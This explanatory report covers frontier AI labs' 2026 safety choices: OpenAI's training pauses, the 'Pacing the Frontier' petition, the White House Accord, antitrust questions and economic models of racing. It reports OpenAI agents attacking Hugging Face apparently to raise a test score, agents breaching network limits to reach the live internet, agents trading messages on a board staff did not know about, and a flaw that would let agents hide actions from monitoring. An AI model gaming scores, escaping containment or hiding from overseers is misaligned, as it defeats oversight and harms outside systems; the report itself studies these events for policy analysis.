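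A chip shortage alone would not explain all the work on safeguards, though, since Anthropic could have limited demand with high prices or usage caps. It also would not explain why Anthropic began to keep business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks, a policy it said carried "real costs" with those customers. Safety concerns and a chip shortage may both have motivated the decision. As in the example, a lab without spare chips gives up less by being careful, so the Mythos decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it had more to lose by waiting.

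The decision also brought publicity. Willison observed on the day that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was warranted. The British tests later confirmed that Mythos was unusually capable. The decision would have drawn attention whether or not Anthropic wanted it, so the publicity is weak evidence about the company's motives.

### Models for internal use only

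On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

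A lab that did this would give up the sales Ball describes but could still use the model for its own research. It would have to pay for the model with income from weaker ones, which would be difficult if a rival released its best model. Ball doubts that anyone would build a $100 billion data centre to serve just 100 approved companies, and a model with no outside customers would be even harder to finance. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell how far ahead the lab was.

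With Mythos, Anthropic was mainly worried about what customers might do, and limiting access reduces that danger. It helps much less when the model itself is hard to control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face when no customer had access to them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Six days after the report, Anthropic announced a six-week delay. Like its April decision, the delay was a step before a wider release rather than a choice to keep the model internal permanently.

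## OpenAI's training pauses and the attempt to slow down together

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models after its agents escaped the closed environments where it trained and tested them. Both pauses were acts of unilateral restraint, since OpenAI had no promise that its rivals would also slow down. Over the same months, people at several labs were trying to arrange a joint slowdown, which they called pacing, so that safety work could keep up with development.

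| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What came before it | Break-in at Hugging Face, discovered on 20 July | An agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Customer products, including new launches |
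| Length | Two weeks, and longer for some work | At most 11 days |
| What ended it | Tighter security and wider monitoring | Repairs, and tests of those repairs |

### The pause after the Hugging Face break-in

In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to get a higher score. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

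OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI described these measures on 18 August, but Kahn dates the start of the two-week pause to late July.

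On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company gave no start date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many experiments involving Astra or cybersecurity were also on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

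The Hugging Face break-in seems to have caused OpenAI's two-week pause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios reported that Altman had said by the end of July that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only about a week later. The framework's rule probably has more to do with the work that stayed on hold after the pause.

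The rule delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than five weeks after deciding that it might be Critical. By then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in a post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

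Rivals seem to have kept training during OpenAI's summer pause. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, but neither appears to have announced a similar pause. In mid-August, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. Much of that growth must have come before OpenAI paused any training.

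### The pause in September

The agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September was supposed to be able to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's safety case for the training run, a structured argument that the risks were under control, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The network restrictions failed, but monitoring detected the agent's access.

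OpenAI stopped the run that day. It "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The full pause may therefore have been slightly shorter than the 11 days between the incident and the restart. OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further attacks on its own defences.

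Unlike the summer pause, this one also stopped evaluations and much of the staff's own use of the models. Customers would hardly have noticed, since OpenAI still held its developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the pause, and launched a range of products, including a personal assistant.

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

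OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

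Other labs again showed no sign of stopping. In late September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, a leaked version of Anthropic's prospectus described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. By the end of October, Google had announced two versions of Gemini 4.

### What stopping cost OpenAI

The two pauses total about 25 days. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, is longer, but it delays a release, and Anthropic did not say it would stop training. So the public record contains no case of a leading lab stopping most of its frontier training for even a month.

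Both of OpenAI's pauses also followed an embarrassing failure. If it had carried on with the same security, it would have risked more break-ins, more lawsuits and perhaps government orders like those Anthropic had faced in June. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to hurry, a lab does better by taking care when it expects the harm to itself from hurrying to outweigh the business it would gain. OpenAI may have been in that position. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a lab would stop when its own security was fine and the danger fell mostly on other people.

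It is hard to tell whether the pauses reduced OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, so it did not lose income as a lab does when it holds back a finished model. Nearly all of both pauses fell in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in that quarter, partly because Astra was impressive. OpenAI's growth may have weakened later. Fortune, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), relayed a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. A delayed model could slow growth, but so could a stronger rival, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

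Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power OpenAI had used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, 2,000 times the higher estimate.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A lab with a fixed number of chips could then do only about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) as much monitored work as before, which is equivalent to losing about 61 days a year. The true figure will be lower if OpenAI can buy more chips or if much of its research needs no monitoring, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a great deal from task to task. Still, a permanent slowdown could easily exceed 25 days, and a rival with laxer monitoring would avoid it.

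OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may also have suffered. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It may also have had financial reasons to wait. The delay gave Anthropic a better chance of listing first. But OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it evidently did not expect investors to treat the pause as a disaster.

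### From a request for tools to a proposal to slow down

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed a scheme in which labs would stop together when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a lab should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under such a scheme, OpenAI's finding about Astra on 7 August, which bound only OpenAI, could also have stopped work at Anthropic and Google.

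On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a mechanism to allow a globally coordinated pause, Axios reported. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. If that happened, a lab's research could speed up so much that its safety staff would have little time to react.

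On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society might need more time, that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody yet had the technical or political means to slow everyone at once.

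Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the petition's text and a count of its signatories. On the first evening, they included 546 people from Anthropic (9.8% of its employees on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). The signatories were a small minority of staff, although many employees do no AI research and some may not have heard of the petition in time. Support was much stronger among senior leaders. Amodei, Pachocki and several of Anthropic's founders signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, while xAI was notably absent.

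The petition soon passed 1,300 signatures, and Willison (2026) noted that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab, had signed. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it within a week (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

Signatories disagreed about how much they were asking for. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought labs had to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. The petition's wording let both of them sign, which gave it more names but made it less informative about what signatories would support in practice.

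Nate Soares objected to that vagueness. He thought phrases such as "develop security measures" made the problem look manageable by ordinary means, but he believed no such measures would contain a machine that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the compromise, because stronger wording would have lost signatures from the people whose support mattered most.

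People also disagree about how useful extra time would be. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents were speeding up the best safety researchers. By this argument, six months is more useful now than it was then, as long as the labs let safety researchers keep using the most capable models during a slowdown. OpenAI's September pause would not have met that condition, because it stopped almost all tool use for those models. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had moved safety work to its new secure systems first.

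Pressure for a slowdown grew after the summer. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The same month, Amodei proposed that the frontier labs slow down together and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could hold safety talks. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the rest of its plan depended on the whole industry.

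Altman answered that the labs could work together on safety without waiting for a waiver. He had told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and in late September OpenAI called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued. These positions were close to Amodei's, but neither man had proposed a limit on the pace of development that both companies would accept.

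### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits:

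- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company acts on them.

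These layers, if applied properly, could have caught some of what went wrong at OpenAI. Before the break-in, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered most dangerous, and its agents had been leaving each other messages for months on a board that staff did not know about. An auditor who asked which runs were unmonitored might have found the gap in monitoring.

The accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops its next model. A lab could set up all four layers and still train at full speed. The layers would slow it only if someone found a problem and the company itself chose to stop work to fix it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually include standards on the pace of development.

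The accord also creates no regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense, so nothing obliges the companies to keep their word. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei and Sacks had disagreed publicly about regulation only weeks before, so their shared support suggests that the accord settled little.

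### Why competition law matters

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between two labs to train fewer models could break this law, because customers would wait longer for better models while the labs saved money. The safety benefits might justify the agreement, but the labs would have to persuade a court. OpenAI's pauses did not raise this problem because OpenAI paused on its own, without an agreement.

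On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Two weeks earlier, state lawmakers had been urging the same companies to coordinate. The claim's weakness is that people can publicly hold the same opinion without agreeing to do anything, and OpenAI's rivals did not visibly slow down when it paused. Even a failed suit can be expensive, though, and lawyers may now advise executives to say less.

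The disagreement between Amodei and Altman over a waiver partly depends on which kind of cooperation they mean. Felstead lists several kinds, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing computing power, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Two labs can tell each other how an agent escaped without restricting what they sell, so Altman is probably right that they need no waiver for that, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. An agreement on when to stop training is much closer to the bakers' agreement, so Amodei has more reason to want legal protection before making one.

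Felstead considers two remedies. Congress could create safe harbours, modelled on laws that already protect some joint research and information sharing, or regulators could publish guidance on what they would allow. Anthropic asked for guidance in 2024, and its later request for a waiver went further. The government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors had recognised that it can benefit consumers, but the guidelines stopped being official policy in 2024.

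Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. An exemption is risky because companies could use it to cover ordinary collusion, and it is hard to remove once an industry depends on it. Guidance is easier to correct, but it only describes how regulators intend to act. Private customers can still sue, as the subscribers did, and courts do not have to follow the regulators' view. Guidance would therefore help most with sharing safety information and least with a joint pause.

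It is safer for the labs to ask the government to impose a slowdown, because American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The petition was addressed to the government, but Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, still expected antitrust problems in arranging a slowdown.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, less than a month after signing the accord. As a public benefit corporation, it is "required to balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose. Anthropic defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors can therefore legally slow down at shareholders' expense, but the duty to balance these interests does not specify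 when they should.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also takes its core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei and his colleagues had asked the government to help them pace this same automated research. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks that automated research is dangerous for everyone but that giving it up alone would be fatal to the company. They also mean that Anthropic gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown until somebody creates a way to enforce one.

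Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week delay without agreement from competitors. Briefly delaying a release is a smaller step than slowing research, so the announcement does not contradict the prospectus. But the delay does support Mowshowitz's suspicion that the company had understated to investors how much it would give up for safety.

### Objections to a joint slowdown

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company helps write rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. He says an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the office that issues American driving licences, and would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, for example by exempting firms whose revenue or training spending is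 below a set level. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided mostly with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

Whether a rule favours larger or smaller labs depends on how it works. If every developer had to pay $20 million for an audit, the fee would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 4% for one that earns $500 million, so the rule would favour the larger company. A limit that applies only to models beyond the current frontier has the opposite effect. If a smaller lab is six months behind and the leaders have to stand still for three, the gap falls to three months. The leaders could still benefit from such a limit, since none of them would have to pay for the next giant training run just to keep up with the others.

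Amodei's other positions lend some support to critics' arguments. According to Willison, he has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways for a smaller developer to catch up. Stopping it might be justified on security grounds, but would also protect Anthropic's lead.

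The other main objection is that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, which Sacks argues would not adopt the same constraints. The effect would depend on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown. If Chinese developers are about eight months behind, as Second Thoughts estimated in the spring, OpenAI's two pauses, which totalled 25 days, equal about a tenth of the gap. If American labs made no progress for six months while Chinese labs continued at their usual pace, the lead would shrink to two months. If American labs worked at half speed for the same period, it would shrink to five months. Chinese labs might also slow down somewhat, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

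Supporters of pacing reply that they want China to take part. The petition calls for an international effort, and Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Kahn notes that some of China's existing AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. These laws show that China is willing to regulate AI, but labelling rules don't make models less capable, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on capability. Amodei himself worries about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, and he would presumably want to keep an American lead during any slowdown. China would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept it behind.

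A government that announced a long slowdown could also expect share prices to fall, because roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes about AI, according to Axios. This risk makes a short or conditional slowdown more likely than a long one.

Any agreement would also need a way to check that the other side had slowed down, as Jason Wolfe of OpenAI stressed when he signed the petition. Release dates would not be enough, because a lab can keep training without releasing anything. The companies' own announcements would not be enough either if they came as late as OpenAI's in October, when it reported that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. A rival that had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have lost those three weeks.

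## Economic models and experiments on racing

A lab that joins a slowdown has to worry about how long a rival could keep racing undetected. Economists have modelled this problem and other reasons for labs to hurry, and researchers have since used methods from psychology to study racing in laboratory experiments.

An early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), describes several teams trying to build a powerful AI first. Each team decides only once how much safety to give up for speed, so none can slow down on condition that the others do too. The less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster becomes. Extra teams can increase the danger, as can better information about rivals, because a leader who knows another team is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

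### Racing and pacing with a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose, at any moment, a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, which they call the safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

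Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r.

If both firms race, they move at speed 1 and get ahead of the safety threshold, but if both pace, they move at speed g and stay level with it. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 in one illustration, with a hazard that grows as the firms get further ahead of safety. In a simpler case with a constant hazard of 0.7 above the threshold, the chance of surviving one unit of time there is about 50%.

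Profits that start at 1, grow at rate a and face a hazard λ have a present value of 1/(r + λ − a). If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 with no hazard, so each firm gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400. If both race, profits grow at 1 but the hazard applies, so each gets 1/(3 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.370. If one firm always races and the other always paces, the racer's profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the other firm's do not grow, but both firms face the hazard.

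| | Firm B paces forever | Firm B races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A paces forever** | A gets 0.400, B gets 0.400 | A gets 0.270, B gets 0.455 |
| **Firm A races forever** | A gets 0.455, B gets 0.270 | A gets 0.370, B gets 0.370 |

If the firms had to choose once and for all, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and both would race. But they can watch each other. Suppose each firm paces until the other speeds up, then races forever. If B reacts at once, A gets 0.370 by speeding up and 0.400 by pacing, so A paces.

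Whether this works depends on the hazard, and two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace, and it equals 0.5 with these numbers. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so a threat to race does not deter either of them.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, here 1, which is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival's speed stays the same. If the hazard exceeds this, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while than race, even against a rival that never slows. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium, where neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy.

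| Hazard rate | Each firm's payoff if both race | Each firm's payoff if both pace | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable.

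Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader facing such a rival gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing at once and 0.340 by first slowing down until the rival catches up. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing. In this range, a joint statement could help even without legal penalties, if each firm believed it and could see whether the other kept to it.

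Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, because firms give up less growth by staying level with it. Patience also helps when the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm cares more about the dangerous later stages. However, if the hazard rises steadily as firms get further ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

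The firms' willingness to pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they are. With a constant hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms slightly beyond the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 0.07 units of time. If it would take longer, they will race on, because they would lose growth by pausing and still face the hazard during the pause. On these assumptions, the firms are therefore least willing to pause when they are furthest ahead of safety. A pause is more attractive if the hazard rises with distance beyond the threshold, because stopping keeps the hazard from rising further.

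### How long a lab can hide its progress

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag L, during which a firm's newest capabilities are invisible to its rival and produce neither profit nor risk. A firm that starts racing can do so for a time L before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from that moment on.

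With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.7, the secret racer's payoff is 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L). When L is zero, the payoff is 0.370, the same as from racing openly against a rival that responds at once. As L grows, the payoff approaches 0.455, the same as from racing against a rival that never responds. It equals the pacing payoff of 0.400 when e^(−2.2L) is about 0.65, which gives L* ≈ 0.20. If the deployment lag is longer than L*, each firm does better by cheating, and pacing fails.

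The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on how dangerous racing is:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last (L*) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

These lags cannot be converted into weeks. If one unit of time were a year, an L* of 0.20 would be about ten weeks, but a discount rate of 3 would mean the firms valued profits a year away at 5% of today's. If a unit were ten years, the discount rate would be a more normal 30% a year, but two racing firms would take a decade to multiply their profits by 2.7, whereas Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter of 2026. Nobody has estimated α, β or the hazard for real labs, so the useful result is that a limit exists and shrinks as racing gets safer.

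The result creates a conflict with safety testing, because a lab that tests a model for two extra months before release also leaves its rivals uncertain about its progress for two extra months, unless it tells them what it has. One way to avoid this is to publish a model's capabilities before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, long before the public could use a model of that class. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators such as METR. Monthly progress reports from an evaluator would limit how long a lab could race unobserved, however long it took to release the model.

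More information therefore helps here, although it could increase the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. Unlike the teams in that paper, these firms can act on what they learn. A firm takes less risk by being careful now if it will find out quickly when a rival cheats.

### Why three labs go faster than a common rule would allow

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds labs up. In the paper's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable and another 5% to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers.

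A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and the labs split the rest equally. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, but a lab that arrives a year before a given rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan compares this race with a common rule, under which all three labs use the research share that maximises their combined payoff. The other cases either remove one of the pressures on the labs or limit how much the rule can delay them.

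| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm its own research does | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

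The common rule cuts research by a factor of about 800, yet takeoff takes less than four times as long. This is because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, and research has diminishing returns, so four times as much computing power only doubles its pace. The delay reduces risk because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime.

The labs race because a lab that delays alone for a month loses more than it would if all the labs delayed together. Under the common rule, everyone arrives a month later and nobody's chance of the prize changes, so each lab loses only the value of the wait, which Gan sets at 0.25% of future value per month. A lab that delays alone also loses some of its chance of the prize, worth another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. It also ignores the harm that its research does to the other two labs, and so counts only a third of the benefit of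 slowing down. It will therefore accept the delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule.

The contest for the prize and the shared hazard reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the added risk between them. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, or 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. If the labs first take account of all the harm they cause, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then cuts only the remaining 27 points. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap. When Gan instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

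One lab's restraint achieves little because the other two can still cause a catastrophe. If one lab alone cut its research share to 0.06% and its rivals carried on as before, the risk would fall from 75% to about 61%. In Gan's calculation, the rivals slow down somewhat, to a research share of 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. If the prize were smaller relative to what every surviving lab keeps, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

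In this model, the White House Accord would not change the labs' speed, because it requires controls and audits but does not limit research. Each lab would gain as much from a head start as before. Audits might still push labs to do more safety work, so Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk falls to 54%, but the labs use some of the extra safety to race faster and put all their remaining computing power into research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. The model does not include the possibility that an audit leads a lab to stop work.

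In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. This argument for openness depends on complete and instant publication, since a lab that published three months late would keep a three-month head start. Gan also treats the danger as loss of control over AI and does not include foreign rivals, so the calculation leaves out two common objections to openness: that criminals could use the findings, and that other countries could.

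Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75% risk, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs will choose it. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on these assumptions and on others, such as the growth of computing power and the speed of safety research. The model therefore shows how competition could produce such a gap, but it is not evidence that real labs would take either 18 or 69 months.

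The method also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then makes the labs choose a research share of 50%. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, though those researchers were not asked to assume such a fast takeoff.

### When firms rush and when they wait for a rival

Competition can also make a firm release too late. *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), models two firms that can each launch now or test first and launch later. A launch shows everyone whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Whoever launches first keeps more than half of the market. The two products may share flaws, because AI companies build their systems in similar ways.

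A numerical example shows how a rush to launch can start. Two firms each have a product, and the market for safe products is worth £100 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that both products are unsafe, in which case launching costs £500 in liability, shared if both firms launch. Testing for one period would reveal whether the products are safe. If both firms test first, they can split only the second period's £100, so each expects 80% of £50, or £40.

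If the first firm to launch instead keeps 80% of the market, a firm that launches immediately while the other waits expects to lose £20 in the first period (80% of £100, minus 20% of £500) and earn £64 in the second. Its total of £44 is more than the £40 each firm would expect if both waited. The other firm would then expect £16 by waiting and £30 by launching too. So both launch untested products and expect £30 each instead of £40.

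The opposite happens if tests reveal nothing and being first is worth less. If the liability is £700 and the first firm's share is 60%, a firm that launches alone expects to lose £12. Its rival waits to see whether the product is safe, follows only if it is, and expects to make £32. Each firm therefore waits for the other and neither launches, even though together they could expect to make £20 if one did.

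Choi and colleagues find that firms tend to rush when the chance of an unsafe product is fairly low, and to wait for each other when it is higher. When the chance is higher still, waiting is also best for the two firms together. Firms are more likely to rush if the first-mover advantage is large or their products are very similar. They can also rush for fear of missing out, even when each would have waited if it had expected the other to wait.

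Google's caution before ChatGPT looks a little like waiting for a rival to go first. OpenAI took the risk of releasing a chatbot that made things up, and Google learned that the public would accept it. But protecting its search advertising would have been a reason for Google to wait even if it had nothing to learn. Labs can withdraw only some models if they prove unsafe. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within days of its launch, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

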